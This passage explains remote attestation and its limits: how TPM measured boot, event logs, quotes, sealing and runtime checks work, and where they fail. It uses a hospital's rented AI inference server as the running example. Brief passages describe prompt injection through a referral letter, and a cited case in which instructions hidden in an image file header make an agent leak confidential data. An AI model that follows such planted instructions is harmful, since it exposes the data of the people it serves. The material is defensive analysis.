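4. The bootloader hashes the kernel and the initrd, a small temporary file system that the kernel needs while starting. It then runs the kernel.
5. The operating system takes over and decides what else to measure.

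If an intruder has replaced the bootloader but the firmware is still sound, the firmware records the altered bootloader's hash in the TPM before running it. The altered bootloader can then record false hashes for the kernel and everything after it, but it cannot hide its own hash, provided that nothing can delete a record from the TPM.

### The extend rule

The TPM meets this condition by restricting how a PCR can change. Restarting the computer resets the register. Apart from resets, the Trusted Computing Group allows only one operation, called extend:

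$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the new measurement, $\|$ joins two bit strings end to end, and $H$ is a hash function. The output of $H$ is always the same length, so one 32-byte register can cover any number of measurements.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this behaves. Let

$$\text{extend}(v, m) = (31v + m) \bmod 1009$$

and start the register at 0. The approved firmware has measurement 17, the bootloader 42 and the kernel 99.

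| What happens | Measurements in order | Register after each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved boot | 17, 42, 99 | 17, 569, **585** |
| Last two swapped | 17, 99, 42 | 17, 626, **277** |
| Altered bootloader | 17, 43, 99 | 17, 570, **616** |

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A change of 1 in the bootloader's measurement changes the final value, even though the next kernel is the approved one.

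The toy rule is not secure. An attacker who has run bootloader 43 has a register at 570 and can easily calculate that extending it with 68 gives 585, the approved value. Real TPMs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen register value.

### Which register holds what

A typical TPM has 24 PCRs. The firmware uses the first eight and the operating system the next eight.

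| PCR | Contents on a typical Linux machine | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Firmware code from the computer's manufacturer | Firmware updates |
| 1 | Hardware configuration, often including serial numbers | Replacing the processor or memory |
| 2, 3 | Code and settings of add-on drivers | Adding or updating a card |
| 4 | Bootloader code | Bootloader updates |
| 5 | Bootloader settings and the disk's partition table | Repartitioning the disk |
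| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | Depends on the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure-boot state and key lists | Switching secure boot on or off, key updates |
| 8, 9 | Commands given to the GRUB bootloader and the files it reads, including the kernel | Kernel updates, new boot options |
| 10 | Files measured after boot | Normal operation |
| 11–13 | A unified kernel image (kernel and initrd in one file), its command line and its extensions | Kernel updates, new boot options |
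| 14 | Extra secure-boot keys that the owner has accepted | Accepting a key |
| 15 | Identity of the machine and its main disk volumes | Reinstalling the system |
| 17–22 | Software started by a dynamic launch | Each dynamic launch |
| 16, 23 | Debugging and applications | Any software, which can also reset them |

PCR 0 covers only code that the manufacturer supplies, so a verifier can rely on it whatever cards the owner adds. The assignments for PCRs 8 to 15 come from the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which describes common practice among Linux projects and has no formal authority. Some firmware departs from the standard layout. According to *Measured Boot*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, coreboot records measurements of its own stages in PCR 2 by default and leaves PCRs 4 to 7 empty. A verifier with rules written for ordinary PC firmware would misinterpret the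 PCR values from such a machine.

Before the operating system takes over, the firmware extends a fixed value, called a separator, into PCRs 0 to 7 to mark where its control ended. Without the separator, later software could add the hash of a firmware component that never ran, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the firmware or the later software had recorded it. If the firmware fails to take a measurement, it extends a different fixed value so that the registers cannot match an approved boot. Not all firmware extends the separator, so on many Linux systems a service extends its own, as the UAPI Group documents.

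### The event log

Nobody can recover the measurements from a final PCR value, so the firmware keeps an event log with one entry for each measurement. Each entry gives the register, the hash and a description of what the firmware measured.

Trusted Firmware's *Measured Boot using a Discrete TPM (PoC)* shows a complete log from a Raspberry Pi 3 fitted with a TPM. The log has three measurements, all in PCR 0, which cover the second-stage loader, the code that stays resident at the processor's highest privilege level, and the U-Boot bootloader. To replay the log, a verifier starts from the register's initial value and extends it with the three hashes in order. The result should equal the PCR 0 value that the TPM reports. A server's log works the same way but has many more entries.

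The log sits in ordinary memory, so whoever controls the operating system can edit it. Replaying the log reveals edited hashes. If the altered bootloader ran and the intruder changes its log entry from 43 to 42, replaying the log gives 585, but the TPM reports 616.

Ryan Hurst, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, warns in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (2026), an essay on his blog Unmitigated Risk, that the hash in a log entry doesn't cover the entry's type or description. An intruder can label a malicious bootloader as the vendor's own without changing its hash, and the replay will still succeed. A verifier must therefore judge code by its hash. Settings such as the secure-boot key lists are easier to check because the log contains the measured data itself, which the verifier can hash again.

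### Checking a quote

With these parts in place, the verifier's procedure is:

1. Send the server a fresh nonce and name the PCRs to report. The server returns a quote and the event log.
2. Check the signature against the attestation key recorded at enrolment, and check that the nonce is the one just sent.
3. Replay the log and confirm that it produces the signed PCR values.
4. Compare the log's entries with reference values, or with rules such as "secure boot is on".
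5. Decide, and issue a signed result to the relying party.

Suppose a server started with bootloader 43. If its operator sends the true log, the replay gives 616 and matches the quote, but step 4 fails because 43 is not an approved bootloader. If the operator edits the log, step 3 fails. If the operator sends an old quote for 585, step 2 fails because it contains the wrong nonce.

The verifier also has to request the right registers. The firmware on this server is unchanged, so a quote covering only PCR 0 would pass.

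Some verifiers skip step 4. *Use Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation framework Keylime, describes a quote over PCRs 0 to 9 and 11 to 14, a replay, and a comparison under a policy the operator chooses. Under the default policy, accept-all, the verifier stops after the replay. This is reasonable while an operator is still collecting reference values, but a pass under accept-all means only that the log is genuine, regardless of what software the server started.

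### Sealing a key to PCR values

With sealing, which BitLocker relies on, the TPM enforces the comparison itself. The owner gives the TPM a secret, such as a disk encryption key, and a policy that names certain PCRs and the values they must hold. The TPM encrypts the secret under a key that never leaves the chip and releases it only if the registers match. If bootloader 43 has brought the register to 616, the TPM will not release a disk key sealed to 585.

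An operator can use the same mechanism to exclude machines from a fleet. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, describes sealing the key a server uses to identify itself to other servers. A server that starts the wrong software then can't use its key, so it can't connect to the rest of the fleet.

The owner can also restrict a secret to one part of the boot. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a secret that only the firmware should have. The firmware seals it to the value that a PCR holds just before the separator. Once the separator has changed the register, the operating system cannot unseal the secret. Linux systems can do something similar with PCR 11. Most of them use systemd to manage startup, and it extends PCR 11 with a short text at each milestone of the boot.

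Updates are the main practical problem with sealing. Even if bootloader 43 is the vendor's security fix, the TPM still gets 616 and keeps the disk locked. The owner can calculate the new value and reseal the key before restarting, but only for registers with predictable contents. The UAPI Group therefore treats sealing and log checking as separate uses. A register used for sealing should contain only things known in advance, while one used for log checking can contain anything the log records. PCR 11 suits sealing because most of its value follows from the kernel image alone.

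The other remedy is to seal the secret to a public key. The TPM then accepts any PCR values that the holder of the matching private key has signed, so an update needs a new signature but no resealing. According to Wisehart, either the machine or a central authority can hold the private key. The central authority is safer, since an intruder who controls the machine might get it to approve the intruder's own software. Signatures for old versions remain valid unless the owner adds rollback protection. Without it, a machine returned to an older, vulnerable kernel would still unlock its disk.

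The TPM checks the registers only when software requests a secret, such as the disk key. After the TPM releases the key, a copy is in the computer's memory, and the TPM cannot erase it.

### Dynamic launch

A chain that begins at reset includes all the firmware, so a mistake anywhere in it can spoil the measurements that follow. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) lets a running machine start a fresh chain without restarting, which is called a dynamic launch. AMD has an equivalent. On Intel machines, it goes like this:

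1. Software that is already running prepares the kernel or hypervisor to launch, and then executes a special processor instruction.
2. The processor resets the TPM registers reserved for dynamic launch. It checks the signature on a small module that Intel supplies, measures the module into PCR 17, and runs it.
3. The module checks the launch against the owner's policy, which can list acceptable firmware and kernel hashes.
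4. The module measures the new kernel or hypervisor into PCR 18 and hands over control.

Ordinary software can't fake a dynamic launch by extending PCR 17 itself. The register holds all ones after a normal restart, and only a dynamic launch sets it to zero, so extending it with the same measurements without a dynamic launch gives a different final value.

The new chain excludes the bootloader and most of the firmware. Even if the first firmware block recorded false values in PCR 0, those values would not affect what the processor and Intel's module record in PCRs 17 and 18.

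A dynamic launch leaves part of the firmware resident in System Management Mode, a processor mode with more privileges than the operating system. Firmware measures that code into PCR 0, so a careful verifier still needs the chain that began at reset. A dynamic launch can take place months after power-on and more than once, but it normally starts a new kernel or hypervisor rather than inspecting the one already running.

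### Reference values that vendors do not publish

Everything so far assumes that the verifier knows which hashes to expect. Hurst writes that no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed, although TPMs have been standard for twenty years.

Part of the explanation is the number of combinations. In Hurst's example, a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initrd configurations has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations on one hardware model and 360 on five. These figures somewhat overstate the work, because the components don't all share one register. If the firmware is in PCR 0, the bootloader in PCR 4, and the kernel and initrd together in PCR 9, separate lists need only 3 + 2 + 12 = 17 values for one model. But a list of valid values doesn't work for every register. According to Keylime, PCR 1 differs on every physical machine that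 boots over the network, because it includes the address of the network card.

The final value also depends on the order of events. Hurst notes that drivers may start in a different order on two boots of identical software. The Trusted Computing Group tells firmware makers to keep the sequence constant between restarts, because sealing fails otherwise. This variation should therefore be a smaller problem for the firmware's registers than for the operating system's.

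Replaying the log avoids both difficulties, because an update then changes only one entry. Hurst says the attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft's Azure all check properties of the log instead of matching exact PCR values. But someone still has to understand the entries, and the entry for a block of firmware often gives only a memory address and a length. Dell records configuration data in PCR 6 in an undocumented format, and Intel requires a confidentiality agreement before it discloses how it makes certain measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 firmware profile replaced the address-and-length entry with one that includes a description, but this helps only on machines whose firmware follows the new version.

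Manufacturers could solve much of this by publishing a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed list of the hashes that their firmware should produce. NSA Cybersecurity's *TCG PC Client RIM* explains that system integrators and resellers can also contribute measurements. RFC 9683, an IETF standard for network devices, requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values. According to Hurst, most manufacturers don't publish reference values because nobody obliges them to.

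Organisations therefore record measurements from a machine they believe to be clean and use them as the reference. If that machine arrived with altered firmware, the alteration becomes part of the approved reference. The hospital can't record even this kind of reference for a rented server unless the cloud company cooperates.

Hurst ranks the available approaches from strongest to weakest, which is also from most to least expensive to operate:

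| Approach | What the verifier accepts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | PCR values on a fixed list | Any update breaks it |
| Event log policy | Boots whose log entries satisfy its rules | Requires knowledge of each vendor's log format |
| Signed baseline | PCR values that a trusted key has signed | Depends on the care of whoever signs |
| Identity only | Any software on a machine with a genuine TPM | Does not check the software |

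Exact matching suits a sealed image that always produces the same measurement, such as an AWS Nitro Enclave (an isolated virtual machine in Amazon's cloud). A log policy is more realistic for the server it runs on. Hurst expects most deployments to mix approaches, and the hospital would probably have to as well.

He also lists what is missing. Firmware makers and Linux vendors would need to publish signed measurements for every release. A public log of those measurements would let outsiders notice if a vendor gave different customers different values. Google already runs such a log for the system images of its Pixel phones. Verifiers also need software that translates the various log formats, and a simple service that takes a quote and returns a verdict. None of this existed at scale as of April 2026.

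The standards are not quite as ready as Hurst says. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs (PRCR)* (2026), which sets out what suppliers of business PCs and servers should deliver, reached version 1.0 only in January. It builds on a draft guideline that the US standards agency NIST stopped developing in October 2024. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which defines the IETF's format for reference values, was still a draft in June. But Hurst is right that the main obstacle is unwillingness to publish reference values. A finished format doesn't make anyone publish them, although a large buyer could refuse to purchase servers that come without a manifest.

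### Approved firmware with known holes

Even with complete reference values, a match shows only that the server started a version its manufacturer released, and that version may have flaws. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues cite LogoFAIL and PixieFail, two sets of vulnerabilities that let attackers run their own code inside PC firmware. With LogoFAIL, an attacker can use a malformed startup image to take over the firmware without changing the firmware's own code, so its hash stays the same.

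The attacker then controls the component that is supposed to measure the next stage, and can make it record 42 but run bootloader 43. The register, the log and the quote all give 585, and every step of the verifier's procedure succeeds.

BlackLotus, malware that runs before Windows, is easier to catch. It gets past secure boot by installing an old Windows bootloader that is vulnerable but still has a valid signature. Measured boot still records the bootloader's hash, so a verifier can reject the machine if that hash is no longer on the verifier's list of approved hashes. Someone therefore has to remove the hashes of vulnerable versions as well as add new ones after each update, or the verifier will keep accepting every vulnerable version the organisation has ever run.

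### Faults in the first measuring code

Nothing checks the first measuring code before it runs unless the processor does. In coreboot, for example, the first block measures itself, so an altered block could record the original block's hash instead of its own. Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot address this by checking the block's signature with code that the processor has already validated. The signature check stops altered blocks, but not buggy ones that the manufacturer signed.

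Sources disagree about whether Boot Guard also takes the first measurement. coreboot's documentation says that Intel designed a mode for this but that it was never deployed, while Hurst describes Boot Guard measurements that verifiers encounter and can't reproduce. A buyer should ask the manufacturer about the specific model. PCR 0 can also help answer the question, because the TPM specification allows it to start from a value indicating that hardware took the first measurement.

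The Raspberry Pi log begins with the second stage of the Arm firmware. Before that, the board's startup code reads several files from a removable memory card, including the firmware's first stage, and none of them appear in the log. Anyone who can write to the card could replace the first stage with one that records the approved hashes. The project is a demonstration and not a product, but it shows that a log can replay perfectly while omitting earlier code that someone may have replaced.

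Firmware can also fail to extend some of the TPM's PCRs. Many TPMs keep a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash algorithm they support. If the firmware extends only the SHA-1 bank, the SHA-256 bank keeps its initial values, and malicious software can later extend it with the hashes of an approved boot. The TPM will sign those values like any others. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires firmware to extend every active bank. A verifier can guard against this by requesting all the banks and checking that they describe the same boot.

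Hurst cites Google's discovery that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside the chip. Such a flaw undermines the hardware that runs the measuring code, and no PCR value would reveal it.

### Recording what firmware does

Since hashes identify firmware without describing its behaviour, Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues built a system called Peacock that records the behaviour. PC firmware offers 65 standard functions that drivers and bootloaders can call, for example to load a program or store a setting. Of these, 45 work only during boot and 20 remain available to the operating system. Peacock adds a driver to the firmware that intercepts calls to all of them:

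1. For each call, the driver logs which component made it, with what inputs and with what result. It then passes the call on unchanged.
2. The driver extends a dedicated PCR with the hash of each log entry and saves the log to disk.
3. After the operating system starts, a second program collects the log, obtains a quote, and sends both to a server.
4. The server checks the signature and nonce and replays the log. If everything agrees, it passes the log to a monitoring tool that searches for suspicious patterns.

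The researchers tested Peacock against four real bootkits, which are malicious programs that run before the operating system. Peacock detected all four in virtual machines with TianoCore's firmware and Windows 11.

| Bootkit | What it does | Examples of what Peacock flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glupteba | Redirects the firmware function that loads programs | A driver loaded from the disk had replaced that function |
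| BlackLotus | Exploits an old signed bootloader | A Linux bootloader ran on a Windows machine |
| LoJax | Writes malware to the Windows disk before Windows starts | An unknown component asked to run just before the handover, and then searched the disks |
| MosaicRegressor | Installs several cooperating firmware components | A component created a stored setting named "fTA" |

The four-out-of-four result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers wrote the rules for bootkits they already knew, and MosaicRegressor's developer could evade the "fTA" rule by choosing another name. The researchers acknowledge that some rules also match legitimate bootloaders, but they give no false-alarm rate. They tested only the logging on physical hardware, a System76 laptop. They noticed no change in how the machine started but published no timings.

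All four bootkits also add or replace code, so ordinary measured boot should have recorded an unfamiliar hash for each. Peacock is most useful to an organisation that lacks the reference values to recognise such a hash, because a driver that redirects a firmware function is suspicious whatever its hash. It might also help against an attack like LogoFAIL, which changes behaviour without changing the hashes, but the researchers didn't test such an attack.

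Peacock's driver runs with the same privileges as the malware it is meant to detect. It has to load before any malicious driver, and it can't detect anything that happened before it loaded. The PCR protects entries that the driver has already recorded, but malware could stop the driver from recording new ones. The hospital alone couldn't install Peacock on a rented server, because somebody has to build the driver into the firmware.

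An intruder who controls the operating system can also stop the program that sends the log. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues suggest comparing Peacock's records with those of other security software on the same machine. If that software reports normal activity but no firmware log has arrived, the missing log is itself a reason to investigate.

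## What a boot measurement leaves unknown once the workload runs

Suppose the hospital's server starts exactly as it should. The firmware is sound, the verifier has good reference values, and the register holds 585, the approved value in the earlier example. Four weeks later the server's quote still gives 585, and it would do so even if an intruder had taken over the kernel in the meantime. The reasoning goes as follows:

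1. Apart from resets, a PCR changes only when something extends it.
2. After boot, software extends the PCRs only at particular events, such as loading a file that the kernel has instructions to measure.
3. An intruder can change what the server does without causing any of these events.
4. The PCRs then keep their old values, and the TPM signs them.
5. The verifier compares those values with its reference values, and they match.

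The TPM, the firmware and the verifier all work correctly here, so replacing any of them with a better one would not help.

### Events that change a register after boot

How far the measurements go depends on the machine's configuration. According to the IETF's *Network Device RIV* (2020), a draft of RFC 9683, the chain normally ends when the system software loads. Linux can extend the chain with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs use them. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, by Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, describes the original version, which measured all executable content before it ran.

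| Event after boot | Effect on the PCRs |
| --- | --- |
| systemd reaches a startup milestone | PCR 11 changes |
| The kernel runs a new program file that IMA has instructions to measure | PCR 10 changes |
| Software performs a dynamic launch | PCRs 17 and 18 start again |
| An intruder injects code into a running program | None |
| An intruder edits a table in the kernel's memory | None |
| The inference program fetches new settings | None |
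| The model reads a patient's notes | None |

Intel's TDX has one register that records the initial contents of a virtual machine and then locks. Its other measurement registers, called runtime measurement registers, accept new measurements for as long as the machine runs. But *The Measurement Chain*, an online guide to confidential computing, notes that these registers record later events only if something extends them, and that most production systems rely mainly on measurements from boot.

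### Thirty days of passing quotes

If the server runs for 30 days and a verifier requests a quote every 60 seconds, the verifier receives 43,200 quotes (1,440 per day × 30 days).

At the end of day 3, after 4,320 of the 43,200 quotes, an intruder exploits a flaw in the kernel and alters its memory so that it copies every patient record to another machine. The intruder loads no measured file and restarts nothing, so the verifier accepts the remaining 38,880 quotes, one a minute for 27 days, while the server leaks records.

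Asking more often doesn't help. With one quote per second, 2,332,800 quotes would pass after the attack instead of 38,880. The value of a passing quote as evidence about the kernel's memory depends on how much likelier a pass is when the kernel is intact than when somebody has altered it. For an alteration that extends nothing, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{intact})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{altered})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

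By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change a probability. If the hospital estimated a 2% chance of such an alteration by day 20, its estimate should still be 2% after 28,800 passing quotes.

The quotes are still worth collecting because they would reveal a restart into different software, or a new program that IMA measured and the verifier doesn't recognise.

### A fresh signature on an old measurement

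The nonce makes these quotes look more informative than they are. Write $t_m$ for the time when the bootloader measured the kernel, $t_s$ for the time when the TPM signed the quote, and $t_u$ for the time when the hospital sends a record. The age of the measurement on which the hospital relies is

$$t_u - t_m = (t_u - t_s) + (t_s - t_m)$$

The nonce limits only the age of the signature, $t_u - t_s$. Twenty days after boot, the signature might be 60 seconds old, but the boot measurement was already 20 days old when it was signed. That second interval, $t_s - t_m$, keeps growing until the server restarts.

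The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), which covers attestation in certificate requests, gives the example of a second-stage bootloader. Its measurement normally changes when somebody updates the bootloader, not because a verifier sent a nonce.

An old measurement of a bootloader is fine because the bootloader ran once and finished. But the kernel is still running, and the hospital cares about its present condition. A customer whose provider advertises "continuous attestation" should therefore ask which parts of the system the server measures again each time and which old measurements it only signs again.

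### Changes that no register records

IMA hashes files, so it misses malicious code that exists only in memory. If the inference program has a memory bug, an intruder can send a malformed request that contains machine code and make the program run it. Other attacks add no code but corrupt the program's stack, which keeps track of function calls, so that the program runs pieces of its own approved code in a harmful order. Even hashing the program's code again in memory would not detect this, because the code has not changed.

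An intruder may prefer to change the kernel's data. The kernel keeps tables of addresses that determine which function handles each kind of request, and an intruder who changes an address can divert requests to their own code. The kernel also stores a user ID for each running program, and overwriting that ID with zero gives the program an administrator's powers. The boot measurement doesn't cover most of this data because the bootloader hashed the kernel's file before the kernel created it.

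When someone runs a Python script, the processor executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as it would any other file. An IMA policy that covers only executables therefore records the approved interpreter but not the script. A broader policy can include script files, but not a script that the interpreter receives directly from the network. Some AI software also generates code for the graphics processor while it runs, to suit a particular model or request size. The verifier may have no reference value for code that didn't exist when the vendor released the software.

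Many programs also fetch settings from a central server. These settings might turn on detailed logging, name the machine that receives the logs, or choose which version of the model handles requests. Changing them can send patient records somewhere new, even though the program stays the same.

The same goes for the model's inputs. A language model takes instructions in the same form as the text it works on, so an attacker can put a sentence in a referral letter that the model treats as a command. This is called prompt injection. It would not change any measurement of the server, because the hospital intends the server to read letters.

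### Time of check and time of use

Security researchers call the general weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which something changes after a system checks it but before the system relies on the result. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) applied this to the TPM, observing that a PCR reflects code and data as they were at measurement, not as they are when the TPM signs a quote or uses a key.

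In their demonstration, the researchers wrote a small login program, let the computer load and measure it, and then used a kernel module to change one byte of an instruction in the running copy. Changing the byte from 0x74 ("jump if equal") to 0x75 ("jump if not equal") made the program accept any wrong password. Unloading the module restored the original byte, so a later inspection of the memory would not have detected the change. Periodic inspections can therefore miss changes that are made and reversed between checks.

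The attack assumes an intruder who can already exploit a kernel flaw to edit the kernel's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. That is a demanding assumption, but a hospital should worry most about this kind of intruder. In one version, the researchers left the login program's page tables unchanged and gave a second program write access to the physical memory that held the login program's code. A guard watching only the login program's tables would have missed this attack.

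Sealed keys have the same weakness. Bratus and colleagues give the example of a certificate authority (an organisation that signs other people's certificates) that seals its signing key to approved PCR values. An intruder who alters the authority's software in memory doesn't change the PCRs, so the TPM lets the altered software use the key.

To record memory changes in a register, they modified Xen, a hypervisor, to watch the memory holding a program's code. The first time anything tried to make that memory writable or swap it for other memory, Xen triggered the extension of a PCR with a random value. In the toy register, extending 585 with 7 gives 989, and every later quote would fail. The prototype detected all three attacks they built. It could not detect an attack that doesn't change the protected code, such as crafted input that misdirects an unchanged program, or a malicious command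 hidden in a database query.

### Why nobody can simply hash the changing parts

Frequently hashing everything in memory, including the data, fails as a run-time check. *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, Kil's 2008 dissertation, explains that a running program's data changes all the time for legitimate reasons, so no single hash is the correct one. A verifier that rejected every unfamiliar hash would reject every working server.

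Kil proposed checking properties that should hold however the data changes, and called this dynamic attestation. For example, when one function calls another, the program saves the address where it should resume. That address varies, but it must always point to the instruction just after a call. If an attack overwrites it with an address that doesn't follow a call, a monitor can detect the change without knowing what the rest of the stack should contain.

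This is much harder than comparing hashes. Somebody has to work out the rules for each program. The monitor has to follow many objects, some of them short-lived, and keep checking them because a single check soon goes out of date. It also runs on a machine that may already be under attack. Kil's prototype, ReDAS, addresses this last problem by checking a program when it calls the kernel and recording any violation in the TPM before the attack can go further. An intruder who then takes over the kernel can't remove the record, because nobody can reverse an extension.

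In tests on real applications, ReDAS raised no false alarms and slowed the programs by 8% on average. But it needed the programs' source code and checked only two families of rules. Kil left open how to find all the properties worth checking and how to attest to the kernel while it runs. If an intruder reached a kernel flaw through a program that broke none of the rules, ReDAS would record no violation.

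### Changed software and unknown use

So far we have mostly considered whether the server still runs the software it started with. We will call uncertainty about this the change gap. A hospital also wants to know what the server did with its records, which the approved software could have used in several ways. We will call this second uncertainty the use gap.

Discussions of runtime security often treat the two gaps as one. Spina and colleagues write that a workload may pass its boot check and then load unauthorised code, suffer a kernel rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) or start sending data out. The first two belong to the change gap, but sending data out can belong to either, since approved software can do it too.

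Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an October demonstration with NVIDIA, which showed that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. The plainest example of the use gap is in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which lists what its design for confidential virtual machines does not protect against. The list includes vulnerable inference code inside the machine and "payload logging by the application itself". This logging can happen without an intruder, since the application's developers may have added it to help them find bugs.

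#### Why closing the change gap leaves the use gap open

Imagine a perfect monitor. It checks all the server's code and every kernel table after each instruction, nobody can deceive it, and for 30 days it reports that nothing has changed. The hospital now knows which program ran all month. Write the program as a function $f$, so that

$$y = f(x, c)$$

where $x$ is everything the program received, $c$ is its settings, and $y$ is everything it sent or stored. The monitor has established $f$. The hospital wants to know about $y$, which also depends on $x$ and $c$.

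A verifier cannot tell from the monitor's report how a server handled a patient's scan, however strict its rules are. The server may have analysed the scan with the agreed model, returned the result and deleted the scan. It may have kept a copy because someone switched on a logging option that the approved program has always had. Or it may never have processed the scan, and the result came from a cheaper model on a different machine. The code on the server is the same in all three cases, so the report is the same too.

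AI agents, models that use tools and act on their own, widen the use gap. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines agents on supercomputers shared by many research groups. Li and colleagues write that existing defences check "identity, but not intent". In one of their scenarios, an attacker hides instructions in the header of an astronomical image file. An agent reads the file, follows the instructions, and sends out confidential data inside its ordinary encrypted traffic to the company that runs its language model. The agent has valid credentials and permission to open the files, and the network rules allow the connection.

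Their own system compares an agent's actions with a list of what its task requires, such as which files it may open and how much data it may send. It detected all four kinds of attack that they implemented. A hijacked agent could still leak a little data without breaking these rules if it used a permitted connection and stayed within its data limit. An inference server that can only return text to the hospital is safer, because a malicious letter may cause a bad answer but gives the model no way to send records elsewhere.

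The use gap also can't be closed on its own. A log showing that the server deleted every scan can't be trusted if an intruder has altered the program that writes it. The hospital needs a reason to trust the software throughout the period the log covers, and a measurement taken at boot provides one only if the software stayed intact afterward.

### Whether a restricted start can settle what happens later

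A boot measurement can, however, cover the rules that govern the machine as well as the programs on it. If those rules allow only harmless changes, a verifier who knows the starting state also knows something about every later state and does not need to check again. Bratus and colleagues express this as a policy that a sequence of permitted events beginning in a good state should lead only to other good states.

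The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. Let $G$ be the set of good states, $A$ the set of events that the rules permit, and $s_t$ the server's state after $t$ events. Then

$$s_0 \in G \ \text{ and } \ \big(\forall s \in G,\ \forall a \in A:\ a(s) \in G\big) \ \Rightarrow \ s_t \in G \text{ for all } t$$

provided that every event that actually happens belongs to $A$. The boot measurement establishes $s_0$, and analysis of the rules has to establish the rest.

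Take a server whose approved image contains only a kernel, one inference program and the model. It has no interpreter, nobody can log in, the disk is read-only, and the network rules permit connections only to the hospital. If these restrictions hold, nobody can start a script or send logs anywhere but the hospital on day 3, and the quote from day 1 was sufficient. Xu, Ahn and colleagues suggested an early version of this approach in *Building Dynamic Remote Attestation Framework*, for machines that also run less trustworthy software. The system first measures its most important processes, then prevents the others from accessing them.

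The reply is valid, and several practical designs build on it. But it needs all of these conditions:

1. The measurement covers everything that enforces the rules, including the policy files and settings.
2. Nobody can loosen the rules without a restart that the verifier would notice.
3. The code that enforces the rules has no flaw that an attacker can exploit while the server is running.
4. Nothing outside the kernel's control, such as resident firmware or a device with direct access to memory, can alter the kernel.
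5. The rules forbid the things that the hospital actually fears.

Careful engineering can meet the first two. Thomas and colleagues use SELinux, a Linux component that restricts what each program may access, and make its configuration impossible to change after boot. They note that the configuration stays in force unless somebody corrupts the kernel. They also advise designers to make the attested properties depend only on a small, measurable part of the system, so that the rules are easier to analyze.

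The third condition is the hardest to meet, and no quote can show that a server meets it, because a hash doesn't reveal undiscovered flaws like the one that began the 30-day example. If the server runs general-purpose Linux, a hospital relying on the reply must therefore assume that a very large program will withstand attack for a month. That assumption is more reasonable for a small, specialised system with few inputs, and least reasonable for a server that accepts complicated files from strangers.

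New information can also undermine the reply without changing any quote. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the server's kernel on day 10. The PCRs still hold the approved values, but the verifier no longer has grounds to believe the third condition holds. Removing that kernel from the reference values protects the hospital from then on, but doesn't reveal whether an attacker who already knew about the flaw used it on day 3.

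When the conditions hold, a restricted start can also narrow the use gap. If the approved image has no means of storing or forwarding a scan, the hospital can conclude that the server didn't keep a copy after it shut down. This works for actions the rules make impossible, but it can't establish that the server ran the agreed model on last Tuesday's scan, because a server that sat idle all Tuesday would have started in the same state.

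## Limiting what can change after boot

The hospital can infer more about the server's state on day 20 from a day 1 quote if less on the server can change in between. To limit changes, the server's operator can lock the disk, permit only signed code, remove every way of logging in, and restart the machine often from a clean image. The hospital can rely on these restrictions only if the boot measurement covers them.

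### A disk that the kernel checks at every read

The Linux feature dm-verity checks each block of a disk when a program reads it. Hashing the whole disk at startup is slow and doesn't catch later changes. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes a system that protects its root disk with dm-verity.

The method uses a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers a group of hashes below it. Suppose the server's image is 8 GiB and each block is 4,096 bytes. One block has room for 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so each level of the tree is 128 times smaller than the one below:

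| Level | Number of blocks |
| --- | --- |
| The data itself | 2,097,152 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 16,384 |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 128 |
| Top block | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root hash. Whoever builds the image puts it in the kernel's startup options, which the boot measurement covers. When the inference program reads a block from the disk, the kernel computes at most four hashes, one per level, and the last must equal the root hash. If somebody changes a byte on the disk on day 12, the next read of that block from the disk fails. The 32-byte root hash therefore lets the kernel detect changes anywhere in the 8 GiB until the next restart. If the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are on the same disk, the operator can't quietly replace them with a cheaper model's.

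### Signed code, no remote shell and frequent restarts

Most servers also need writable space for temporary files, where an intruder could save a program and run it. Code-signing enforcement prevents this by allowing code to run only if an approved key has signed it or it is on an approved list. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes a protected layer that guards the page tables and enforces this rule on Apple devices other than the Mac, because Apple designed macOS to run any code. Strict enforcement rules out software that generates new processor code while it runs, as some AI software does.

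Remote login can undo these protections. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) gives the example of a protected machine that runs SSH, the usual program for remote login, with its firewall off. An administrator could log in and change the code after the machine has sent out its signed hash. The paper recommends an operating system with SSH, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled. Administrators then can't repair a running server, so they have to replace its image and restart it.

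| Restriction | What it rules out | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified disk | Changed programs, settings or model weights on the disk | Changes to copies already in memory |
| Signed code only | New programs, including ones saved in temporary space | Misuse of approved code, and scripts if an approved interpreter accepts them |
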